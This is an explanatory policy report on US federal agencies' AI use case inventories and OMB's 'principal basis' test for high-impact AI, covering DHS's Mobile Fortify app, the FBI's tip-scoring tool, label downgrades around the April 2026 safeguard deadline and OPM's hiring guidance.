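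Agencies may also withhold an entry from the public where the law or government-wide policy protects it, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. They should remove only the details they cannot release, and OMB forbids withholding information to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 24 entries with withheld details in the merged 2025 file, 15 of them from NASA. The file would not show that an agency had removed an entry completely.

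It is unclear how much AI the public inventories leave out. The FBI's top AI official said in 2026 that the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, FedScoop reported. National security work and new approvals may each explain some of the difference. The inventories also omit AI that DOGE deployed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

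### The counts from 2022 to 2025

When Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for agencies' first AI use case inventories in late 2022, 76 percent of 220 agencies and sub-agencies had no public inventory, though some of those may have had no AI to list.

Most of the inventories that did exist were incomplete or inaccurate. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) found that 20 of 23 large agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses for fiscal year 2022, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five agencies gave full information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing development stage, and two listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

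New guidance for the 2024 inventory defined the stages of development and set 11 topic areas, which made entries easier to compare. In *AI in Action*, the outgoing administration's chief information officer announced more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies on January 15, 2025 (Martorana, 2025). OMB was still processing updates, and by January 23 its total was 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

The two 2024 totals explain why published growth rates for 2025 disagree. OMB's 2025 file has 3,611 entries. Government Executive compared that with 1,757, in line with the first announcement, and reported growth of 105 percent. Brookings compared it with the later total and reported 69 percent. The lower figure is the better one, because it uses the more complete count for 2024. (A third version, in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026), has 3,611 as more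 than double 2,133. It is 1.7 times as many.)

The number of agencies also varies between reports. Government Executive counts 56 submitting agencies for 2025, while Brookings counts 41, the number with entries in OMB's file. The other 15 most likely sent only a notice that they use no AI, or only the certification for common commercial uses.

| Edition | Entries | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 (GAO's audit of large agencies) | About 1,200 | 20 |
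| 2023 (Brookings) | About 720, or a fifth of the 2025 total | 21 |
| 2024, as announced January 15, 2025 | 1,757 | 37 |
| 2024, as of January 23, 2025 | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 with entries, 56 submitting |

The apparent fall between 2022 and 2023 probably does not mean that agencies used less AI. The inventories that GAO audited had a field for whether each entry was releasable, so they could include entries that the public never saw.

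Not all of the 3,611 entries are systems in use, though news reports often treat them that way. By AI Analytics' count, agencies listed 1,479 as not yet deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,040 as deployed and 314 as retired. The count doesn't assign the remaining 338 to any of these stages. CDO Magazine's figure of more than 1,800 systems deployed or in pilots matches the file only if nearly all of those 338 are also deployed or in pilots.

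Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice supplied just over half of the entries. The 11 smallest agencies on the list supplied 60 entries in total. Science was the most common topic, followed by administration, IT, law enforcement and health, but agencies left the topic blank on many entries.

### NASA and the research rule

NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025. Spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that neither NASA's strategy nor its use of AI had changed in any major way. She said changed requirements and feedback on the 2024 submission had led NASA to report research and development uses it had previously left out. She did not say which requirements had changed, but her explanation is consistent with OMB's new exception for research aimed at agency applications.

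The number of entries government-wide rose 69 percent, from 2,133 to 3,611. NASA accounted for 407 of the 1,478-entry increase, or 27.5 percent. Without NASA, the total rose 51 percent, from 2,115 to 3,186.

NASA's count had changed with the rules before. It was one of the two agencies with the most uses in GAO's audit for fiscal year 2022, but it reported only 33 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Officials from NASA and the Energy Department attributed the 2024 drop to a clarified definition of research, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), which is also the source of the 2023 and 2024 figures below.

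| Agency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 157 | 271 | 447 |
| NASA | 33 | 18 | 425 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 367 |
| Energy | 178 | 79 | 340 |
| Homeland Security | 41 | 183 | 238 |

NASA and Energy together account for 668 of the additional entries in 2025, or 45 percent. Without them, the number of entries grew 40 percent. That is only a rough estimate of the growth in AI use, because some of Energy's increase may be new AI and other agencies may also have reported more fully.

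The evidence of real growth is better for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. GAO asked 11 agencies to confirm which of their entries used it, and the number rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. A change in the definition of research cannot explain that rise, because the same change lowered some agencies' totals. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the 2025 file for Brookings, attributed the latest government-wide rise to better reporting, new uses "and also NASA".

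### Following a system from year to year

An outsider would have to follow each system from one edition of the inventory to the next to tell new AI from newly reported AI. OMB has agencies give each use an identifier for this purpose and forbids them to reuse identifiers, but it lets them remove the identifiers from their public lists. The merged files for 2023 and 2024 left them out, according to Brookings, and some agencies do not maintain them at all.

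Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and found just over 1,000 uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. About 1,100 uses from 2024 had no match. Agencies were supposed to keep discontinued uses on the list and mark them as retired, so many of the unmatched entries were probably renamed, moved to the collective list or left out under the new rules. The public files don't show which of these happened to each entry.

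Some entries also became less detailed. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described how it managed the risks of its systems and protected veterans from inappropriate uses. Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the 2025 edition had less of this information. She said the department may still be taking the same care, but the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.

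Other agencies left required fields empty. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact entries for 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards. Readers cannot tell from an empty field whether the agency skipped the work or just did not report it, so AI Analytics records such fields as "not stated."

The 2025 edition was also late. FedScoop reported that internal guidance from June 2025 gave agencies until November 4 to submit their entries and until December 2 to publish them. The submission deadline fell during a 43-day government shutdown, which the administration cited when it moved publication to January 28, 2026.

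OMB's merged file followed in April. Several agencies were revising their own lists around then because the safeguards for high-impact AI were due on April 3, so checking the merged file against an agency's own page can catch changes the file lacks. When AI Analytics rebuilt its tally from OMB's file in August, the tally still included the 238 entries Homeland Security had posted in January, although the department had since deleted at least one.

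### Homeland Security's inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which use AI to identify, track and screen people. Outsiders have therefore scrutinized its inventory more than any other agency's.

The early inventories were unreliable. GAO's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that DHS did not check whether the uses on its list were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not. In October 2024 DHS made a manager in each of its components responsible for accuracy, and GAO closed its related recommendation. The department's inspector general separately found that DHS had kept 66 uses from an internal list off its public one without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information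 in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

The inventory DHS published in December 2024 was much better than the previous one, and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called it "a significant achievement" by comparison. The new inventory had a field for whether each use involved face recognition, as the archived page of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) shows.

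DHS posted its next full inventory on January 28, 2026. Law enforcement was the most common purpose, accounting for 86 of the 238 entries, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Tech Policy Press counted at least 23 entries involving face recognition, face matching or similar identification in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. ICE had added 25 uses since the previous summer.

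### Mobile Fortify

One of the additions was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets an officer photograph a person's face and look for a match in government records. ICE began using it on May 20, 2025. The public learned of it on June 26, when the news site 404 Media published leaked emails, one of which told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* records these events.

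DHS issued a version of its inventory in July 2025 without the Mobile Fortify app. It first listed the app in January 2026, eight months after ICE started using it, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The delay did not necessarily break OMB's rules, which require one edition a year and only encourage updates in between. A later due date for the 2025 edition added eight weeks to the delay.

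In the meantime, outside groups had to rely on leaks and privacy paperwork. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, published a coalition letter in November objecting that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specific to the app. The letter cited a preliminary DHS privacy review that had found the app required an assessment.

ICE's entry, which a third-party viewer of DHS data reproduces under the title *AI Use Case Inventory*, explains fairly well how the app works. The app captures face images, contactless fingerprints, and photographs of identity documents and sends them to CBP. CBP runs them through government matching systems and returns possible matches with biographical information. ICE says the app's purpose is to confirm identities in the field when officers have limited information, and that its benefit is speed. ICE also says it neither owns the matching models nor tested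 them, and it refers readers to CBP's separate entry for them.

ICE marked the app as deployed and high-impact, but listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals as "in progress". Eight months after deploying the app, ICE was still working on testing that should come before deployment. The viewer shows the same answer for operator training as for monitoring protocols, which may be a copying error.

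ICE's entry also omits the scale of the system and some of the ways officers use it. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents were drawing on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. The entry mentions immigration enforcement, authorized investigations and victim protection.

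In an updated entry dated June 12, 2026, DHS answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" when asked whether it monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights. It gave no monitoring results or error rate, EconoTimes reported.

In February 2026, GAO found that the January edition of the inventory contained the required information. But in October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) charged in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they also argued that the public could not judge the risks and effects of particular systems from the inventory.

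Both can be right about Mobile Fortify, because GAO's finding concerned whether the information was there, and an entry of "in progress" counts. None of OMB's 32 fields covers how often a system is wrong, how many people it has been used on or what happened to them, so an agency could fill in every field for a face-matching app and the public still couldn't tell whether it works.

### What DHS removed in 2026

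The update also changed other entries, some for the better. DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard fields and corrected the entry for an ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews. The January edition had listed the tool as not yet deployed, but the new version gave a start date of June 2025, so ICE had been using it for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

DHS gave no reason for other changes that removed information from its inventory, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). CBP reclassified an identity app for travelers as not high-impact and deleted the safeguard answers it had already published. ICE moved a license plate reader from deployed back to pilot and deleted its safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress". DHS removed a customer service assistant at the Transportation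 Security Administration from the list.

OMB requires agencies to answer questions about safeguards only for high-impact systems in full deployment, so an agency that lowers a system's classification, or calls it a pilot, no longer has to publish those answers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told FedScoop that agencies were giving the least explanation for the decision that most needed it.

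DHS gave a reason in some cases. It wrote that ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that extracts addresses from records such as warrants, outputs only addresses, which are not a principal basis for decisions. It described a visa database tool as an advanced search function. The department did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment before publication in either January or July 2026, so this account of its position relies mostly on the inventory entries.

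### How much should agencies disclose?

The best argument for narrower reporting is that AI is now so common in commercial software that, according to OMB, listing every instance individually is "impracticable". Giving every spelling assistant its own entry would also make Mobile Fortify harder to find. Listing much of the agencies' research has the same effect, as NASA's 407 extra entries suggest. They made science the largest category in the file but contained little information about AI that already affects people.

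The weakness of OMB's shortcut is that it relies on the agency's own judgment of what is high-impact. For example, a tool for summarizing reports is on the list of 20 common uses. If an official relies on its summaries to decide a benefits claim, the agency should report that use individually, but the public would know of it only if the agency had recognized it as high-impact.

Agencies can reasonably keep some information out of the inventories for secrecy, since a detailed account of how investigators find people could help a suspect avoid being found. Secrecy is harder to justify for Mobile Fortify, because by January 2026 the press had already described the app, and DHS itself published what the app captures and where it sends the data.

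Critics want fuller disclosure for several reasons. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* warned that unreliable or biased tools can expose people to unfair scrutiny, detention and travel restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued on more commercial grounds that detailed inventories help companies see what agencies need. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology urged other agencies to learn from DHS's mid-year update, because a year is a long time to wait for information about such a system.

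The critics make a stronger case for better entries than for more entries. Agencies already have much of the missing information. They could publish the identifiers that OMB requires, keep old safeguard answers visible when a classification changes, and give a written reason for each downgrade, as DHS did for its visa database. Reporting error rates would take more work, particularly for an agency like ICE that uses another agency's models. But M-25-21 already requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deploying them, so the results for those systems should exist.

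## How do agencies decide which AI systems need safeguards?

Each agency decides for itself, based on how much weight an AI system's output carries in decisions that affect people. OMB's AI policy requires safeguards only if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. In that case, the agency must test and monitor the system and, where appropriate, offer an appeal. Agencies mostly kept their risk labels from one administration to the next. But removing a label takes less paperwork than granting a waiver, and some agencies removed labels just as the safeguards were due.

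### The 2024 and 2025 tests

The 2024 memorandum already used the phrase "principal basis", so Brookings is only partly right that the test changed with the administration. It describes a shift from AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome in 2024 to AI that is "the principal basis" for it in 2025.

OMB's M-24-10, issued in 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, listed 14 purposes that affect safety, such as controlling an electrical grid, and 14 that affect rights, such as screening job applicants. An agency had to presume that AI was safety-impacting or rights-impacting if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The agency's chief AI officer could then overturn the presumption by finding that the system met neither category's definition. Both definitions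 depended on whether the output was a principal basis for a decision, and the safety definition also covered output that directly produced an action.

In M-25-21, OMB kept "principal basis" in the definition of high-impact AI and added it to the presumption that listed uses are high-impact. The new list has 15 categories, but it covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Under a literal reading, an official who thinks a tool merely informs a decision has no presumption to overcome. OMB added in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself. It also warned that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

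| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What agencies must presume is risky | AI that controls or significantly influences a listed activity | AI that is a principal basis for a decision in a listed category |
| Definition that decides the matter | Principal basis for a decision, or (for safety) output that produces an action | Principal basis for a decision or action |
| Who can find that a listed use does not qualify | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
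| When OMB hears of it | Within 30 days, with evidence | On request, according to the main text |
| What the public sees | A summary and justification, recertified each year | A summary and justification |

The changes in procedure probably matter more than the changes in wording. In 2024 one senior official had to make each finding personally and defend it to OMB within a month. Now a lower official can make it, and OMB may never ask to see it. (A table at the end of M-25-21 does tell agencies to report such findings to OMB directly, so the memorandum is not consistent on this point.)

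OMB wrote "a principal basis", so a decision can have several. An official who reads it as "the principal basis", as Brookings paraphrases it, will find that fewer systems qualify for safeguards.

OMB could have left agencies with less to judge. While it was drafting M-24-10, some commenters asked for a complete list of risky uses, and others wanted tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected both in its March 2024 reply, arguing that federal missions were too varied for a complete list and that the risk of a given use depends heavily on context. That reasoning is hard to dispute, but the decision leaves each agency to judge its own tools.

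### An FBI tip-sorting tool under both tests

The FBI receives far more tips from the public than its staff can read promptly, so it scores them with an algorithm named Complaint Lead Value Probability. The algorithm reads the text of an electronic tip, or a synopsis of a phone call, and predicts how likely the tip is to be a useful lead, for example because it contains a threat to life. Staff review the highest-scoring tips first. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* describes the algorithm, based on two versions of the Justice Department's inventory and on internal emails.

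According to the 2023 inventory, the FBI also used the score to screen social media posts directed to the bureau and forwarded only those above a set threshold for review.

The second use is easier to classify under the 2024 test. "Monitoring social media" for law enforcement was on OMB's list, and the score clearly influenced the outcome, so the FBI had to presume the tool was rights-impacting. That presumption would also be hard to overturn on safety grounds, since a low-scoring post went unread only because of its score, and an unread post might contain a threat to someone's life.

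Whether safeguards were required is less clear for the algorithm that scores phone calls and electronic tips. The list covered AI that produces risk assessments about individuals, but this algorithm scores tips, not people. A chief AI officer could also have argued that the score only sets the order in which examiners read tips, and that the FBI bases its next steps on the examiner's judgment. But the 2024 safety definition included output that itself "produces an action" with the potential to affect human life, and sending a warning about a shooting to the back of a long queue could be such an action.

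The 2025 test gives the same answer for social media posts but a less clear one for ordinary tips. "Social media monitoring" is still on the list, and a score that alone decides whether anyone reads a post is surely a principal basis for that decision. For ordinary tips, an official could conclude that the relevant decision is the examiner's and that the score only informs it. The result depends on which decision the official considers, and OMB gave no rule for choosing.

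The Justice Department seems to have removed the risk label. Brookings found that nine of the department's law enforcement uses of AI lost theirs between 2024 and 2025, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Brookings does not name the tool, but its description closely matches the department's earlier account of this one, so they are probably the same. The department's reason for the change is unclear. The FBI may also have stopped filtering social media posts in this way since 2023, which would make the change easier to defend.

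FBI officials have described the human role differently. Jacqueline Maguire, who led the bureau's science and technology branch, said that a person still assesses every tip. FBI Director Kash Patel wrote in May 2026 that every tip now receives a lead value, and he said in an interview that humans alone "would never sift through them all", according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). The two officials' accounts are compatible if people eventually read everything that enters the queue, but the order in which they read it matters more as the queue grows.

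The bureau knew early on that the tool could miss things. In a September 2019 email that FedScoop obtained, an FBI technology specialist pointed to two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow", but noted that the sample was very small. ICE has deployed a comparable tool, which it labels not high-impact. According to its inventory entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the tool uses a language model to summarize tips and help sort them.

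### The minimum practices

An agency that does apply the high-impact label must carry out seven practices. OMB retained most of what M-24-10 had required but loosened several parts. (The 2024 practices aimed at discrimination are left to the next section.)

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | What M-24-10 required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test against expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks | Test in realistic conditions, and do not use the AI unless the results show that it works and the risks are under control |
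| Impact assessment | Document purpose, data, likely effects, costs and the comments of an independent reviewer; a named person signs to accept the risk | Similar content, with independent evaluation as a separate practice |
| Monitoring | Test and review periodically, where feasible | Human review and renewed testing at least once a year |
| Training | Periodic training specific to the system | Much the same |
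| Human oversight | Suitable oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable | Identify the decisions that AI may not make without a person |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | The same where practicable, plus notice to people whom an AI-based decision harmed (rights-impacting AI only) |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Consult affected communities (rights-impacting AI only) |

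Losing the notice rule weakens the appeals practice, because people who don't know that AI contributed to a refusal are unlikely to ask for a human to review it. Other laws may still require notice of the refusal, but not necessarily of AI's role in it.

Agencies without access to a vendor's code or data could sometimes still meet these requirements. OMB tells them to query the system and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and collect the results.

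Agencies have also had a long time to prepare. M-24-10 required them to adopt an earlier version of these practices by December 2024, although they could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. Four months after that deadline, M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 and gave agencies, including those that had not complied, until April 3, 2026, to adopt a slightly lighter set of practices.

### Ways out of the safeguards

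The first way an agency can avoid the safeguards is to reclassify the system. If the use falls into one of the 15 listed categories, an official must document why it does not meet the definition and notify the chief AI officer. OMB also required agencies to publish a summary of each finding and its justification within the same 365 days. But OMB's later reporting instructions explain only how to publish waivers and set no date for publishing these findings.

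An agency can also exempt a system by running it as a certified pilot. OMB requires pilots to be of "limited scale and duration" but sets no maximum number of users or months, so a pilot that keeps growing could stay exempt for a long time. Agencies should still apply the safeguards to pilots where practicable.

An agency's duty to apply safeguards also ends when it retires the system or moves it back to development. That makes sense if the agency actually stops using the system. But an agency could change the stage listed in its inventory and keep using the system, and outsiders could not easily tell.

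The remaining option is to waive one or more practices. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, after a written risk assessment, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Even if a use is secret, the agency must publish how many of its uses have waivers and how many practices it waived for each. OMB added the annual certification and public summaries in 2024 after commenters complained that chief AI officers would have too much discretion.

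A waiver is the most visible way for an agency to avoid the required safeguards, but agencies rarely use it. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 of the compliance plans due that September. Nearly all mentioned waivers, but no agency said it had granted one. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that by April 2026 the Energy Department was one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department did not classify as high-impact. The tool didn't need a waiver, so granting one was harmless, but it suggests some confusion about the rules.

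Agencies probably grant few waivers because an official who doubts that a system needs a practice can avoid all the required practices by writing a memo to the chief AI officer, and so has little reason to ask that officer to waive just one. Agencies may instead have met the requirements and needed no waivers, but the evidence from April makes that unlikely for several of them.

### How agencies have applied the label

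Agencies use different procedures to classify AI. According to FedScoop, the Energy Department formed a working group that wrote a checklist, and the Labor Department uses an impact assessment form that it continually reviews. The Transportation Department has a committee that advises its chief AI officer on how AI affects safety and rights, and a database that tracks each decision. Some small agencies reported that they had no high-impact uses and briefly described how they would assess one.

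The number of risky uses rose after the change of administration, but their share of all uses fell. Brookings counts 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in the 2024 inventory, or 16.5 percent of the total, and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3 percent. Part of the drop came from NASA, which added about 400 entries, mostly for research, and labeled only one use high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14 percent.

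Brookings also traced individual AI uses by matching agency and name across 2024 and 2025. Of the matched uses that carried a risk label in 2024, 175 (85 percent) were still high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had no risk label in 2024 gained one in 2025, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

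The system looks fairly stable, but the 175 and the 32 account for only 207 of the uses that agencies flagged in 2024. The other 144 have no match in 2025. Agencies may have renamed them, retired them or stopped listing them. If many of them dropped out of the high-impact category, the true rate of downgrading would be much higher than 15 percent.

Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for AI that they presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be. That is about one for every four uses that kept the high-impact label. Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the same "principal basis" reason for these judgments.

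The label is also concentrated in a few departments. AI Analytics counts 215 high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs and 114 at Justice, together almost three quarters of the total. Health and Human Services reported more AI than any other agency but only two high-impact uses. Some of that difference is expected, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals while much of the health department's work is research and regulation. But OMB's list also includes the allocation of care in public insurance, and the health department runs Medicare.

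Agencies have not always followed the high-impact label with the required safeguards, or at least not with public evidence of them. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics looked at all 445 high-impact uses, deployed or not, and found that agencies had established an appeal process for 16, were working on one for 78, marked the question as not applicable for 34 and gave no answer for 317. Many of those blanks are legitimate, because agencies do not have to answer for systems they have not fully deployed.

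### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the seven practices in place or stop using the systems that lacked them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with their inventories.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Answers in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired |
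| Labor | It had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short, and its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring still in progress and independent review not complete for that use |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; nothing on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
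| EPA | It was still confirming the status of its uses | A records system no longer high-impact; the one deployed high-impact use short of the requirements |
| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses relabeled as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to terminate anything | No risk levels for any use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No update |

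Veterans Affairs had the most to do and has the best record. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses had incomplete entries, but that figure probably describes the inventories before the department's update, since ninety complete entries would be a fifth of all high-impact uses in the government. Completed fields do not prove that the department did the work well, but they give auditors something to check.

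A NASA spokesperson said the safeguards were in place, but the agency's inventory listed one as unfinished and another as not done. On a strict reading of the rules, NASA should have stopped using the system or waived the missing practices. EPA was in a similar position with its one deployed high-impact use.

The State Department's retired pilot is weak evidence that the deadline forced any agency to stop using an AI system, because properly certified pilots were exempt. Labor and NASA both said they had dealt with uses that did not meet the requirements, but FedScoop does not name any system that either agency shut down.

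Justice and Homeland Security, which posted no update, together hold 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38 percent. In January, none of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses had completed the required steps, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said at the time that the Justice Department had failed to report on its safeguards for a second year in a row. Homeland Security was working under a partial shutdown when the deadline passed, and it filled in most of its missing answers that summer.

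Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, saying "People knew this deadline was coming up." He has a point, because the practices closely resembled those of March 2024, so agencies had two years to work on them. Veterans Affairs also managed to comply with far more deployed systems than most agencies.

### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

An agency may report no high-impact AI because it has not looked for any. The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the agencies that listed none in its inventory. In September 2026, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The SBA also had not convened its AI governance board or finished an AI strategy.

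The inspector general focused on a pilot, missing from the inventory, that looks for fraud in pandemic relief loans. In January, SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it announced that it was expanding the work. The inspector general believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact, but SBA's managers said it did not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", in the words of the advisory.

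The inspector general has the better case under the list of categories, because it includes detecting the fraudulent use of government services. The managers might still be right under the definition, if investigators build each case from loan records and use the model only to decide where to look. The managers could also have claimed the pilot exemption, which is a separate question from whether the use is high-impact. But that exemption requires a certificate from the chief AI officer, and the managers would have trouble showing that an expanding program is limited.

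SBA agreed to all six recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact AI. This is the clearest case so far of an independent official examining a classification and disagreeing with it. Finding the problem required an inspector general with access to the managers, because nothing in the public inventory could have revealed it.

### Hiring tools

OPM has given the most detailed account of what "a principal basis" means. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which its director sent to agencies on August 27, covers four groups of uses that OPM considers generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related documents, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring. OPM consulted OMB but stated that its views are not official OMB determinations, and each agency must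 still document its own determinations.

OPM's test for whether an AI tool is a principal basis for a decision is "functional, not formal". An agency should ask what actually justifies the decision. If a tool finds and summarizes the relevant parts of a résumé, and an official reads the underlying documents and decides based on them, the official's review is the justification. If officials approve the tool's output without reading the record, the tool is a principal basis regardless of the formal procedure, and the agency must apply the safeguards. The same is true when an official's written reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the AI's.

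The official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone, and the tool must identify the documents behind each output. OPM also expects agencies to check samples of the tool's output for accuracy, especially when the tool would remove an applicant from consideration. Other duties, such as veterans' preference and accessibility, apply whether or not the use is high-impact.

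The standard conflicts with the reason for buying the tool, which is to save time. Summaries probably save officials much time only if they stop reading every application in full, which would make the tool high-impact. OPM wants to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, which adds pressure to rely on the summaries. An agency also has to classify the tool before anyone has used it at scale, so it can only predict how carefully officials will read.

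OPM applies similar reasoning later in the hiring process. Its table of examples treats even AI that scores and ranks candidates as typically not high-impact if, among other conditions, an authorized official reviews and certifies the scoring plan and the results. This is much harder to accept than the résumé example because a ranking combines many judgments into one number, and a reviewer would need to score the candidates again to know whether the order was right.

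### The case for a narrow test, and the objections

In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, gives the best practical argument for a narrow test. He wrote that agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. An employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misuse while others get the benefits, so people "freeze". Delay also does harm, because federal hiring takes 87 days on average and some applicants take other jobs in the meantime.

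A broad test can also weaken the safeguards, because agencies have few people who can run tests and review assessments, and time spent on harmless tools leaves less for risky ones. Commenters on the 2023 draft warned OMB that its definitions could cover harmless uses. Labor's one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, may be an example of the caution Starr has in mind.

Wirtschafter told FedScoop that "principal basis" was "extremely narrow as a definition." Friedler, who had worked on the Biden policy, thought the definition made little technical sense. She argued that high-impact AI usually informs a person as part of a larger process, and that it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

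Friedler is right that her question is easier to answer, but it would cover far more systems. A search engine that an investigator uses to find a case file is part of the decision-making process, and so is a spelling checker. Her objection also applies to M-24-10, the Biden version, whose definitions relied on the same phrase. But M-24-10 also presumed that influential tools needed safeguards, so an agency had to argue that its tool did not.

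Anex-Ries accepted that OPM's guidance was a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he told FedScoop that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still fall outside the safeguards. He also pointed out that the high-impact label does not forbid anything, and OPM itself wrote that the label "is not a prohibition on adoption". If so, labeling a borderline tool adds only the cost of the seven practices, and the case for a narrow test depends on how high that cost is. No agency seems to have published that figure, although OMB requires each impact assessment to include the system's costs.

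A presumption that AI systems need safeguards if they influence decisions, with a quick and public way to overturn it, would largely address both concerns. Agencies could still exempt a harmless tool, but they would have to give a reason that others could check.

### Corrections and evasions

Some reclassifications are probably corrections. The Energy Department reclassified two systems, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff mostly use general office tools like these to draft and summarize, so the original label may have been a mistake. EPA's records management system may also have been mislabeled. NASA said it first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then found after assessment that they did not meet the criteria.

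Energy and EPA both removed labels around the deadline, when keeping them would have meant finishing the safeguards or no longer using the systems. The timing looks suspicious but proves little, because a deadline is also when an agency first looks closely at labels applied in a hurry.

It is more useful to ask whether the system or the way staff use it has changed. If neither has, one of the two labels was wrong. The Department of Justice could cite the new memorandum, because its *AI Inventory* stated in January 2025 that it would reassess its labels as uses and policies changed. That reason is weaker than it seems, because both memoranda included "principal basis" in their definitions. The policy change could justify removing the label from a tool that the department had flagged only because of the 2024 presumption, without checking it against the definition, but not from a tool that had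 met the definition.

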